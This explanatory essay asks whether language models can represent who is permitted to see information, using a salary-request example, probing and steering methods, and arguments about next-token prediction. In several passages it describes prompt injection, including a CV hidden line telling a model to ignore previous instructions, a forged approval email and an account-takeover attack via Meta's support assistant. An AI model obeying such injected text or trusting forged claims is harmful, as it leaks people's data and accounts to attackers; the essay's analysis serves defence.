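# Whether next-token language models can represent authorisation, trust and confidentiality

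## How a language model receives requests, and why permission is a problem for it

A large language model is a computer program that developers train on a very large body of writing to predict which piece of text comes next. With further training, they turn it into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks. Companies now connect such assistants to mailboxes, personnel records and payment systems. These assistants receive requests that they should fulfil for one person but refuse from another. They also read messages that may be false or forged, and handle facts that only some people are allowed to know.

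People disagree about whether a program built for prediction can represent authorisation, trust and confidentiality. Some security specialists think it cannot, because all it does internally is predict the next piece of text. Others reply that predicting human writing well requires keeping track of who is speaking and what that person is allowed to do. Both views depend on what happens to a request on its way into the model.

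### Tokens, layers and activations

Software first cuts a text into tokens, short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. In OpenAI's guide to harmony, the text format for its freely downloadable gpt-oss models, the answer "2 + 2 = 4." becomes eight tokens: 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19 and 13. The number 17 stands for the digit 2 both times, and 220 is a space.

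The model takes the tokens so far as its input. Zhong's *Pretraining Large Language Models* describes the output as a probability distribution over next tokens, which assigns a number to every token in the vocabulary, with the numbers adding up to one. Training compares this distribution with the token that came next in the text. If the model gave that token the probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred, and zero for certainty. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the penalty slightly smaller, and repeats this across an enormous quantity of text. Nobody has to label the text for rank or secrecy, and the model learns about them in this phase only if doing so lowers the penalty.

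A language model processes text through a stack of steps called layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each layer computes a new vector for that token from its old one and the vectors of the tokens before it. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. By the middle of the stack, the activation for "salary" in a question about Ben's salary can carry information about Ben, the question and anything that came earlier. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last layer's activation at the final token. To generate text, software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

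Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that an activation must both supply context for later tokens and help predict the next one, and that these two functions compete for space in the same vector. If a model distinguishes a payroll officer from a curious colleague, the difference must appear somewhere in its activations, and researchers look for it with simple classifiers called probes.

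### From base model to assistant

This first training produces a base model, which continues text. Given the question "What is 1+1?", as Ye and colleagues note, it might produce "What is 2+2?", since a sum on a page often has another below it. Early users avoided this by writing the question as a line of dialogue and adding the label "Assistant" underneath, which made an answer the likely continuation.

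Post-training builds that trick into the model. Developers train the base model further on conversations in a fixed format and reward responses that people or other programs judge to be good. The model still takes in tokens and outputs probabilities, but the penalty no longer covers every token. According to Ye and colleagues, standard practice excludes the user's words from the penalty. The model then learns to produce replies without learning to imitate questions, and its activations over a user's message can be devoted entirely to understanding it.

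### One sequence with role tags

A person using an assistant sees a chat window, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens. This sequence contains the company's instructions, the user's message, any documents the software has fetched and the model's own earlier reasoning, one after another. Role tags mark where each part begins and what kind it is.

In the harmony format, each message begins with a special token, number 200006 on the list, followed by the name of a role, another special token that marks the start of the content, the content itself, and a token that closes the message. There are five roles. A "system" message holds settings such as the current date, and a "developer" message holds the instructions of the company that built the product. "User" normally means the person typing, "assistant" means the model's own output, and "tool" means results from other software, such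 as a retrieved document. The model's reasoning appears in the same sequence as an assistant message, in a channel that the guide advises developers not to show users.

OpenAI also ranks the roles, so that when instructions conflict, system takes priority, followed by developer, user, assistant and tool. Ye and colleagues describe how developers intend models to treat text with such tags. The model should respond to user text but recognise that it may be hostile, act on its own reasoning, and use tool text as information but never obey it. How far trained models conform to these intentions is an empirical question.

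OpenAI (2024) explained in a specification of how its models should behave that the application, not the model, sets the role tag on a text. The same document describes "user" as the role for input from end users and also as a catch-all for other data that a developer wants to supply. The tag therefore records only the channel through which a text arrived. It does not include the writer's name or job title, and in some products it does not guarantee that a person wrote the text.

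### Agents, and the salary example

An agent is a system that can make decisions and act towards a goal with little human supervision, roughly as defined in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). An agent driven by a language model acts through text.

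OpenAI's guide shows the loop with a weather service. The developer message lists the available functions, each with a name and the inputs it takes. A user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model generates a line of reasoning, then a message addressed to the weather function with the city as its input, then a special token that signals a call. At that token the surrounding software stops the model, runs the function and adds the result (sunny, 20 degrees) to the sequence as a tool message. It then runs the model again on the whole sequence, including the earlier reasoning, and the model generates either another call or an answer. The model generates only text throughout, while the software fetches the weather using whatever access the company has given it.

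Suppose a company gives such an assistant access to its salary files. Ana, who works in payroll, types "What is Ben's salary?" A colleague from another department types the same words. The assistant can also read the inbox, where one email includes the sentence "Payroll has approved this request." The company wants Ana, but not the colleague, to get the figure. It has probably never decided how the assistant should treat the email.

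If the software passes on only the typed words, and all else is equal, the two requests give the model exactly the same sequence of tokens, from which it computes the same probabilities. Even a better model could not tell Ana from her colleague unless something in the sequence differed. The difference could be a line that the software adds after login, giving the person's name and department. It could also be a claim that the person types, such as "I work in payroll", but the colleague can type that too. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom*, an opinion piece of June 2026, contrasts a sentence, which does not carry the caller's identity, with a direct request from one program to another, which does.

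### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this problem, the confused deputy, long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, kept statistics about its own use in a file in its home directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write to files there. The compiler also let each user name a file for optional debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

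Hardy found no faulty line of code. The compiler was a deputy, acting on behalf of both the user who started it and the company. Each gave it authority, the company through a licence, and the compiler could not specify which authority it was using when it opened a file.

The obvious fixes were inadequate. Banning output to the compiler's directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there, and banning the name of the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. The staff added a command that let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler.

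The salary assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It reads the files on the company's authority and answers anyone who types to it. When the colleague asks for the salary figure, the file system checks the assistant's access, not the colleague's, and releases the figure.

Attackers exploited a gap of this kind at Meta in 2026. They asked the company's AI support assistant to attach their own email addresses to other people's Instagram accounts, then had password resets sent to those addresses. Meta said 20,225 people were affected, according to TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen using AI support* (2026). Stack Overflow says the assistant worked as designed, but a separate component that should have matched the email address to the account never ran its check. The case is poor evidence about what a model can represent, because the design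 assigned the judgement to that component. It does explain why people want models to make such judgements. Stack Overflow argues that a human support worker might have sensed something wrong and refused, and that companies have long relied on such discretion without writing it down as a rule.

### Prompt injection

Hardy's user supplied a file name, and the compiler treated it as a file name. A language model, however, may treat part of the material it is processing, such as the email in the salary example, as an instruction. When text from an untrusted source has this effect, the attack is called prompt injection, a term from 2022.

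In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C illustrates the problem with a recruiter's tool. The developer instructs a model to score whether each CV meets a job's requirements, then adds the CV to the same prompt. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, it has followed an order from someone who never had access to the system.

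SQL injection, mentioned in the post's title, is an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop it with parameterised queries, which fix in advance what is command and what is data, so that the database engine cannot run commands contained in the data. A language model does not enforce role tags in this way, although they look similar. A tag is one more token in the sequence, and its influence on the output depends on training. David C doubts that a complete fix for prompt injection will ever exist, since in his view a model only predicts the next token, and he calls it an "inherently confusable deputy".

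Confusion about authority can occur without prompt injection. The colleague asks for Ben's salary through the user role, where requests belong. The email would have been a plain attempt at prompt injection if it had contained the instruction "Send Ben's salary to this address", but it contains only a claim about permission. If the assistant relies on that claim, the colleague still gets the figure.

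### Four questions in one request

"Is this allowed?" covers four separate questions in the salary example, and a system can answer any one of them correctly and the others incorrectly.

Authentication means establishing that a speaker is who they claim to be, and according to NIST's glossary it is often a precondition for access. Most companies authenticate people with a login, but the result reaches the model only if the software writes it into the model's input sequence.

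Authorisation is a requester's standing permission to do a given thing or see a given item, under stated conditions. Even specialists use the word in different ways. NIST's glossary lists more than a dozen definitions of *authorization*, some for the permission itself and some for the act of granting or checking it. The colleague may pass authentication and still have no right to the figure. Ana has that right, though perhaps only for payroll work.

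Whether the assistant should believe what it reads is a question of trust, and knowing who wrote the email does not settle it. A real payroll officer may have written the email by mistake or with a different request in mind, and even a forged email would be accurate if payroll had in fact approved.

Confidentiality is the duty to pass information only to those who may have it, on the terms under which it was given. Even if Ana is allowed to know Ben's salary, an assistant that posts it in a channel with ten other readers discloses it to them too. An answer can also reveal confidential information when the user is allowed to see every source behind it. If Ben works in a team of two, the other member can work out his salary from the team's average and their own. Booth and colleagues ask how an organisation can determine whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several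 sources, and they leave the question open for public comment.

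## What it means for a model to represent something

Machine-learning researchers often call any activation a "representation" of the model's input. In this sense, models can trivially represent permission. If the software adds Ana's department to the sequence, the activations change, so the model represents her department, just as it represents every comma. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept this as useful engineering vocabulary, but point out that philosophers usually require a state to play the right role in the system as well as track something. Whether models can represent permission is open to dispute only in this stricter sense.

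### Information, use and error

The main accounts of representation start from information. An activation carries information about a property if knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the property. Suppose half of all salary requests come from people authorised to have the answer. The uncertainty about whether a requester is authorised is then one bit, as with a coin toss. If the activation always makes authorisation either 90 or 10 per cent likely, 0.47 of a bit remains, so the activation carries 0.53 of a bit. The information carried is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where Z is the property, h the activation and H the uncertainty, or entropy.

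A state can carry information about a property without representing it. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) observes that tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow has no knowledge of animals. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) therefore adds two criteria: the system must use the information to perform its task, and the state must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property.

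The last criterion lets representations explain mistakes. Harding imagines that BERT, an older language model, judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that a researcher suggests it mistook the noun "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some state inside BERT represents parts of speech and can be wrong about them.

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) gives four conditions he considers jointly sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour. Robust behaviour survives small changes in circumstances. A map of Toronto meets these conditions for someone who can navigate by it, but not for someone who can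 only use it to soak up spilled milk.

Yetman leaves misrepresentation off the list. Harding included it, arguing that the accuracy of a system's representations explains whether it succeeds or fails. Yetman replies that a driver who reads an accurate map with the compass reversed will reliably get lost, while a driver who keeps to the highways will arrive even if the map is wrong about all the other roads. The outcome depends on how the driver uses the map as well as on its accuracy.

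Harding and Yetman also disagree about tasks, and this disagreement matters more for the salary assistant. Harding relates representation to a particular task, while Yetman expects it to help explain behaviour across many. A model might use a state about permission when someone asks "May this colleague see Ben's salary?" but not when answering the colleague. On Harding's account, the model represents permission for the first task but not the second, while on Yetman's, it is doubtful that the behaviour is robust enough for the state to count as a representation. On either account, a good score on questions about permission is weak evidence about what the model will disclose.

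### What a state is about

A state may carry information and affect behaviour, yet represent something other than what it seems to. Landau and Keren explain this using the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. If a horse in poor light triggers the same activation as a dog, the activation might represent "dog" and be wrong about the horse, or it might represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and be right both times.

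An activation may respond both to Ana's request and to a colleague typing "I work in payroll". We can't tell from this correlation whether the activation represents permission or a claim to permission. If it represents permission, it is wrong about the colleague, but if it represents a claim to permission, it is right about both.

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in which a state represents whatever its function is to respond to. In the classical versions, that function comes from evolution. The philosopher Nicholas Shea allows it to come from learning as well, which makes the idea applicable to language models. There would then be a stronger case that a state represents authorisation if post-training shaped it because it helped the model refuse unauthorised requests than if it merely reflects how often "payroll" occurs near "salary".

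Hofweber and colleagues similarly distinguish base models from post-trained ones. They argue that a base model's internal states serve to help predict text, so a false state that predicts well is not defective. Training that rewards truthfulness can make truth a standard that those states have to meet. Their argument is about belief, however, and a model can represent something without believing it.

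In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) take five conditions for representation from theories of content. They ask whether a model's internal states carry information about what they represent, have causal effects, were selected by something like evolution, follow ordinary patterns of reasoning, and have a structure that mirrors what they represent. They argue that language models satisfy all five.

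Evidence for structure includes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who gave GPT-3 examples of colour names paired with numerical colour codes from one part of the spectrum and tested it on another. According to Yetman, the right name was among the model's three most probable answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. This is well above chance but far from a complete map of colour. The corresponding evidence for permission would be states that fit together. For example, if Ana's access ends at five o'clock, the model should treat her request at six as unauthorised.

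In *Use and usability*, a collaboration between philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish four aspects of a representation rather than choosing a single definition: it carries information, the information is useful for the system's goals, its format is usable, and the system actually uses it. Useful information can be in an unusable format. For example, the signal from the retina contains enough information to identify an object, but the brain must process it much further before it can do so. Conversely, a rat's brain might hold easily readable details of the texture of a maze's walls that do not help the rat find food.

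### How a linear probe works

Correct behaviour alone does not show which internal states produced it, so researchers also examine the model's activations. Yetman imagines Maha, who has to collect her children from school by a route she has never driven. If she gets there, she may have used a map, tried every road, or turned right at each junction out of habit. Similarly, an assistant that refuses every salary request will correctly refuse the colleague without distinguishing the colleague from Ana.

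To build a linear probe for permission, researchers collect requests and label each one as permitted or not. They run the requests through the model, leaving its parameters unchanged, and record the activation at a chosen layer and token. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability that the request is permitted. Training adjusts the probe's weights to reduce the same kind of penalty as in next-token training, with the correct label in place of the next token. They then score the probe on requests it was not trained on, and often repeat the procedure at other layers.

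A low penalty on those new requests shows that the activation carries at least a certain amount of information because, as Harding explains, the probe's expected penalty cannot be lower than the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A weighted sum is simple enough that later layers could plausibly compute it, which is why Baker and colleagues describe linear readability as a common stand-in for a usable format.

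Many studies report a probe's success as its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the probe gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose three permitted requests score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three forbidden ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The permitted request scores higher in seven of the nine possible permitted–forbidden pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC measures only the ranking, but a working system also needs a cut-off score above which it grants a request.

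### Patching and steering

A probe can find a signal that the model does not use, so researchers also change activations and observe the output. In patching, they replace an activation with one from another run. They could run Ana's request with her department in the sequence and save the activation at one layer and token. They would then run the colleague's request and insert the saved activation at the same layer and token. If the model now gives the figure, something in that activation affects whether it refuses.

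Steering shifts an activation instead of replacing it. Researchers find a direction *v* that separates permitted from forbidden requests, for example by using the weights of a probe, and add a multiple of it to the activation *h*: h′ = h + αv. A positive α should make the model more likely to disclose information, and a negative α less likely.

The best-known demonstration uses Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board or rules. Their probes could identify the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Nanda and colleagues later changed the activations so that they represented a square as holding the player's own disc instead of the opponent's. Yetman reports that the model's predicted moves then fitted the altered board.

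Editing the permission signal has to change the output in the right way. If the edit also makes the model worse at arithmetic, it has disturbed more than permission. To test whether a model uses information about a property, Harding proposes an intervention that makes every plausible probe for that property less certain while leaving the activation otherwise unchanged. As a control, probes for other properties should give roughly the same readings as before.

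The strength of an intervention also affects what can be concluded from it. In an experiment that Yetman describes, Templeton and colleagues raised a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its original value, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature can affect the output, but not what effect it has at ordinary strength.

If a model's output stays the same after an activation is edited, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the model wasn't using the activation. Yetman compares this to a house that catches fire from a grease fire and a lightning strike at once, and would still have burned if only one of them had happened. Similarly, a model may carry Ana's department in the activations of several tokens, so that changing one of them leaves enough of the signal in the others.

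### Why a high probe score can mislead

The labels may correlate with something other than the intended property. In a study Yetman discusses, Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA's activations to separate true from false statements. The probes were 72 to 97 per cent accurate, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, for some probes to below chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had detected something that merely accompanied truth in the original datasets. A permission probe would have the same weakness if every permitted request in its training set mentioned payroll. Researchers can guard against this by including forbidden requests that mention payroll and permitted ones that do not.

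A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself rather than find it in the model's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a probe could recover the list of moves from Othello-GPT's activations, learn the rules from its training labels and calculate the board, even if the model had never done so. Researchers test for this with control tasks, which replace the real labels with random ones assigned to particular words. A probe that does equally well on the random labels is able to memorise them. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, note that accuracy can be similar for real and random labels, and instead measure how few bits are needed to transmit the labels using the activations.

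The usual precaution is to keep probes small, but *Pareto Probing* (2020) describes two objections. Some researchers prefer complex probes because they better estimate all the information present, and others see no reason why a network should store everything in a form that a weighted sum can read. Small probes suit the question here, which is what information the model could readily use. Their failures are weaker evidence than their successes, because the information may be present in another form.

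Finally, information that a probe can read from a model may play no part in the model's behaviour. Only an intervention can test whether it does, however good the probe is.

### The floor and the ceiling

The model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot carry more information about a property than the text does. A probe score is therefore impressive only if a simple reading of the text would have done worse. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to place every score between two reference points. The floor is the score attainable from a stated set of simple inputs, such as counts of words or short strings of letters. The ceiling is the score attainable from the full input. The share of the distance between them that the probe covers is

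U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg's main example uses small models that take the results of several studies as input and estimate the effect they all measure. To weigh the studies properly, a model has to infer how much their true effects differ, which is not in the input. Garg probed for the studies' total precision, which depends on this hidden quantity, and scored the probe by R², the share of the target's variation that its predictions account for.

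The probe scored 0.64. The simple input, which here was only the stated sampling errors, gave a floor of 0.01, and the full input gave a ceiling of 0.82. So U = (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.63 / 0.81 = 0.78.

Garg then changed the data so that sampling error dominated, and the probe's score fell to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, to 0.47, and the floor rose to 0.09, so U = 0.31 / 0.38 = 0.82. The new data contained less information about the hidden quantity, and the model recovered about the same share of that information, so the lower score is not evidence that the model's representation had deteriorated.

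The correction can also give a probe a negative score. In Othello, knowing who placed each disc, while ignoring captures, is enough to describe the board with an accuracy of 0.80. A linear probe that classified squares as black, white or empty scored only 0.74, which gives a U of −0.30. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty" instead, a linear probe scored 0.99, covering 92 per cent of the distance from 0.80 to perfect accuracy. The activations encoded the board relative to the player whose turn it was.

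Whether a truth probe reveals more than the text alone depends on the test. On statements about which of two numbers is larger, a classifier that saw only the text scored 0.97 or more, so probes trained and tested on those statements reveal little about what the model represents. But Marks and Tegmark's probes, trained on number statements and tested on Spanish–English translations, scored 0.97, while the text classifier scored 0.49. Garg also found that probes trained on both plain and negated statements about cities scored high on negated translations. The failure that Levinstein and Herrmann reported therefore does not extend to every truth probe. Published probes for user demographics are weaker evidence of what a model represents, because a classifier that sees only the text predicts the labels about as well.

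The gap between floor and ceiling can close in two ways, and both can happen with salaries. If payroll staff send all the permitted requests and nobody else ever mentions payroll, a word count is enough to identify the permitted requests, so the floor rises to the ceiling. If the software passes only the typed words to the model, the two requests are again identical, so the ceiling falls to the floor. No probe score from either set-up could show that the model had worked out who had permission.

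The method depends on which simple inputs set the floor, and a weak floor makes any probe look good. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier method that also measures what activations add to a baseline, but has no ceiling. In Garg's example, the gain over the baseline roughly halved when the data changed, although the model still recovered a similar share of the available gain.

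The ceiling is exactly 1 for Othello. Garg could not estimate it for the other published language-model probes and set it to 1, so their values of U are approximate. Garg defines U for R² and accuracy, but not for AUROC. When a study reports AUROC, it is safer to compare it with the text-only floor, which is the AUROC of a classifier given the wording but not the activations.

### Four tests for permission, trust and confidentiality

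The accounts differ on what "representation" means, but they and the objections to probes suggest four tests that apply to any of the properties in the salary example.

1. The property can be read from activations. A probe separates permitted from forbidden requests that played no part in its training.
2. It can be read beyond what the wording gives away. The probe beats a text-only classifier on the same requests.
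3. It affects behaviour. When researchers patch or steer the signal, the model discloses or refuses accordingly, and its other abilities stay roughly as they were.
4. It stays correct when surface cues mislead. The signal remains at "forbidden" for a colleague who falsely types "I work in payroll", and at "permitted" for an auditor with access who never mentions payroll.

The tests become more demanding, but a model can pass a later one and fail an earlier one. If a signal does no better than the wording but still controls disclosure, the model is acting on a surface cue, and anyone who learns the cue can get the figure. A signal that passes the first two tests and fails the third may still be useful to an engineer building a monitor, even though the model does not act on it.

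The fourth test should tolerate some error, because on Harding's account a representation can occasionally be wrong. One successful lie therefore does not prove that a model fails to represent permission. But if the signal follows the word "payroll" whenever the word and the permission do not match, it is better described as representing the word.

### The concept of permission and this request

A model may have a general concept of permission and still not represent that the request it is processing is permitted. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish a model's weights, which are lasting and encode what it learned in training, from its activations, which exist only while it processes a particular input. The weights can store general knowledge, such as the fact that payroll staff can usually see salaries. Whether Ana may see Ben's salary today depends on her company's records, so the model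 has to work that out from the input and represent the result in its activations.

Researchers can easily mistake a representation of authorisation as a topic for a representation of whether a request is authorised. A probe trained to separate passages about access rights from passages about cooking would find a signal for the topic. Steering the model along that signal might make it talk about approvals, much as the Golden Gate Bridge feature made Claude talk about the bridge, without affecting which requests it treats as approved.

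A test of whether a model represents a particular request as permitted must keep the topic and wording fixed and change only the facts. Researchers could write a sequence with a rule that only payroll may see salaries, followed by a staff list. In one version, the list puts Ana in payroll and a colleague in marketing, and in the other their departments are swapped. Ana then asks for Ben's salary. Both versions contain the same words, so a classifier that counts words cannot tell them apart, and the model's general knowledge about payroll departments is the same in both. If the model represents whether this request is permitted, its activations must differ according to the department listed for Ana.

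## Whether predicting the next token rules out modelling the speaker

Some sceptics think the training method already rules out modelling the speaker, which would make the test with the swapped staff list pointless. In their view, a program that learned only to predict the next token has no use for a fact such as "this request comes from payroll", so anyone who looks for that fact in the activations will find word patterns at best.

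### The sceptical argument

David C gives a compact version in his NCSC post. It has four steps:

1. A language model only ever predicts the most likely next token from the text so far.
2. Predicting the next token involves no distinction between instructions and data.
3. Developers who train a model to put instructions first, or who mark which text is data, are therefore overlaying the distinction on a technology that does not make it.
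4. Developers can therefore reduce the risk of prompt injection but may never eliminate it.

He states the first two steps without qualification and hedges the last. He is writing about instructions and data, but the same reasoning applies to speakers. If a next-token predictor cannot represent the difference between a command and a quotation, it probably cannot represent the difference between Ana's command and a colleague's.

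*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, a 2024 essay by the security specialist Bruce Schneier on his blog, Schneier on Security, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing language models with old phone networks. In the 1960s, anyone could make free calls from an AT&T pay phone by playing a 2,600-hertz tone, which a toy whistle from a cereal box could produce. AT&T could change its tones or try to keep them secret, but it could not stop this kind of trick while voices and switching commands travelled along the same path. A new system introduced in the 1980s solved the problem by moving the commands to a separate channel. Schneier thinks prompt injection has the same cause. Developers can block a particular attack once they know about it, but there are endless variations, and data and commands still reach the model together.

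Schneier's argument does not depend on what a model computes internally. AT&T could have installed a detector that distinguished most whistles from genuine signalling tones, but the shared path would still have been open to any whistle it missed. Schneier also expects someone will eventually find a way to separate the two paths in AI systems, but the first two steps of David C's argument make such a separation hard to imagine.

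### What the training objective settles

The first step is true of a model's output, which even after post-training consists only of probabilities for the next token. But the argument also assumes that the model computes nothing else internally, and the training objective does not show that. The training penalty does not depend on how the model arrived at its probabilities, so training will strengthen any internal computation that lowers the penalty. For example, Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of moves, and its activations came to encode the board.

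*Taming AI Bots* (2023) defends the stronger reading. It describes successful pre-training as producing a representation of the input that is sufficient for predicting the next token and minimally informative about everything else, including what sentences mean. It concludes that the model "maintains no representation of the space of sentences". The description is a reasonable idealisation, but it counts against the conclusion. A representation sufficient for prediction must keep any information that changes the next-token probabilities. If payroll officers and marketing staff continue the same sentence differently, clues about who is writing change those probabilities, so the model cannot discard them without predicting worse. It can discard only the facts about the writer that don't affect the text.

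Other critics of the slogan point to what happens after pre-training. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, compare language models to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started improving it for play. Developers have likewise optimised language models for answering questions and giving advice, so these tasks are now part of the models' purpose. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, accepts that the slogan describes how base models learn, but considers it a mistake to treat next-token prediction as a complete account of the deployed system.

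This is right, but it doesn't show that a model has any particular internal state, just as we can't work out Play-Doh's chemistry from the fact that it is a toy. The more useful argument in Grzankowski and colleagues is about explanation. They imagine one system trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so that fact cannot explain why the first is good on 1970s pitchers and hopeless on whisking an egg. Similarly, if an assistant gives Ana the salary figure and refuses her colleague, it is predicting the next token in both cases, so that fact explains neither response.

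The second step is no stronger than the first. People respond differently to an order than to a quotation of one, and their written replies reflect the difference. Telling the two apart therefore helps a model predict those replies. Experiments would have to show whether base models actually make this distinction.

The word "overlay" in the third step is also misleading. Lin points out that post-training changes the same parameters that encode the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a detachable filter to a neutral core. Training usually starts from random parameters, so even the distinction between nouns and verbs is learned, and if learned distinctions do not count as the model's own, it has none.

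David C's contrast between a distinction that a system has learned and one that it enforces is sound. Databases use parameterised queries to enforce the distinction between commands and data. A model that has learned to ignore commands hidden in data will usually ignore them, but an attacker can keep rewording a command until the model follows it. This is enough to support the fourth step of the argument even if the first three fail. The step would also hold for a model with an excellent internal representation of who is speaking.

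### Form and meaning

Bender and Koller (2020) raise a more fundamental objection, about what anyone could learn from text. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), they define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between a form and the communicative intent that someone uses it to convey. They define understanding as recovering the intent from the form. They argue that a system that learns from form alone cannot learn meaning, however much text it is trained on, because its data never include the intents.

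"Climbing towards NLU" illustrates its argument with an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two stranded islanders. The octopus becomes very good at predicting how one of them replies, then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It handles small talk well. But when the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus, which has never encountered a coconut or a rope, replies "Cool idea, great job!" because that phrase used to follow similar messages. When she asks how to fight off a bear with a couple of sticks, it has no idea what she means.

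If the argument works, it also counts against modelling speakers, because the intent behind "Payroll has approved this request" might be to report an approval or to fake one. But Bender and Koller say the argument does not apply to systems whose training data include more than form, such as reading-comprehension sets that specify how pieces of text are related. Post-training uses people's judgements of which replies are good, so the argument does not directly cover the assistants that companies now connect to salary files.

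*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) adds that the argument succeeds under only some definitions of meaning, and that no prediction about tasks carried out entirely in language follows from it alone. Much of authorisation is a task of that kind. A model could work out from a written rule and staff list that Ana is allowed to see salaries, without any contact with the real Ana. Contact with the world matters later, when someone has to establish that the person typing is Ana.

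The dispute over meaning continues, though the two sides are partly talking about different things. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that meaning lies in how internal states relate to one another, so nobody can determine it from a model's architecture, data or objective. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the answer depends on how meaning is defined, because a model that lacks reference, the link from a word to its object, might still have something like what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) responds to the octopus thought experiment with evidence that researchers can map the vectors language models compute for words onto those that vision models compute for images, closely enough to retrieve the right visual concept from text alone.

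That last finding is more relevant to physical objects than to permission, which has no appearance. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) is more relevant to permission because it proposes that language models learn the compressed picture of the world that people use and write down, not the physical world itself. Job titles and access rights exist only because people recognise them, and people write a great deal about them. A model that has only text is therefore at less of a disadvantage with them than with physical objects.

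### Predicting a text by inferring its author

Andreas (2022) gives the most direct reply to the next-token argument in *Language Models as Agent Models*. He claims that models, while predicting text, sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced it. He also claims that these representations affect what the model writes, much as a person's intentions affect what they write.

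His starting point is how the training text came about. People with different beliefs and goals each formed an intention and put it into words, and the training data preserve only the words. To predict them well, a model has to allow for differences between writers that it never observes. By the ordinary rules of probability,

p(next | text) = Σₐ p(next | a, text) × p(a | text),

where *a* ranges over the possible authors. The probability of the next word is an average of what each author would write, weighted by how likely it is that this author wrote the text so far.

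Suppose a document comes either from a payroll officer or from someone in marketing, and the two are equally likely at first. Then the word "deductions" appears. The officer would use it at that point with probability 0.08 and the marketer with probability 0.01. The probability that the officer is writing rises to

(0.5 × 0.08) / (0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.89.

If the officer would write "ledger" next with probability 0.3 and the marketer with probability 0.02, the probability of "ledger" is 0.89 × 0.3 + 0.11 × 0.02 = 0.27. A model that kept the two authors equally likely after "deductions" would give it 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.16.

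When "ledger" comes next, the first model's penalty is 1.31 and the second's is 1.83. When it doesn't, the first model's penalty is slightly higher, because it gave the word a higher probability. If we count all other words as a single outcome, the average penalty is 0.58 for the first model and 0.62 for the second. Training therefore rewards using clues about the author, even though nobody has labelled the authors.

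A model could satisfy the formula without containing a state for the author. The formula holds for any consistent set of probabilities, and a model could reach 0.27 by learning only that "deductions" makes "ledger" more likely. For two words, that is the simpler solution. In a long document, hundreds of words are clues to who is writing, and the writer's identity affects thousands of later word choices. A model that kept a running estimate of the author would not have to learn separately how each clue affects each later word. An author state is therefore plausible, but finding one requires an experiment.

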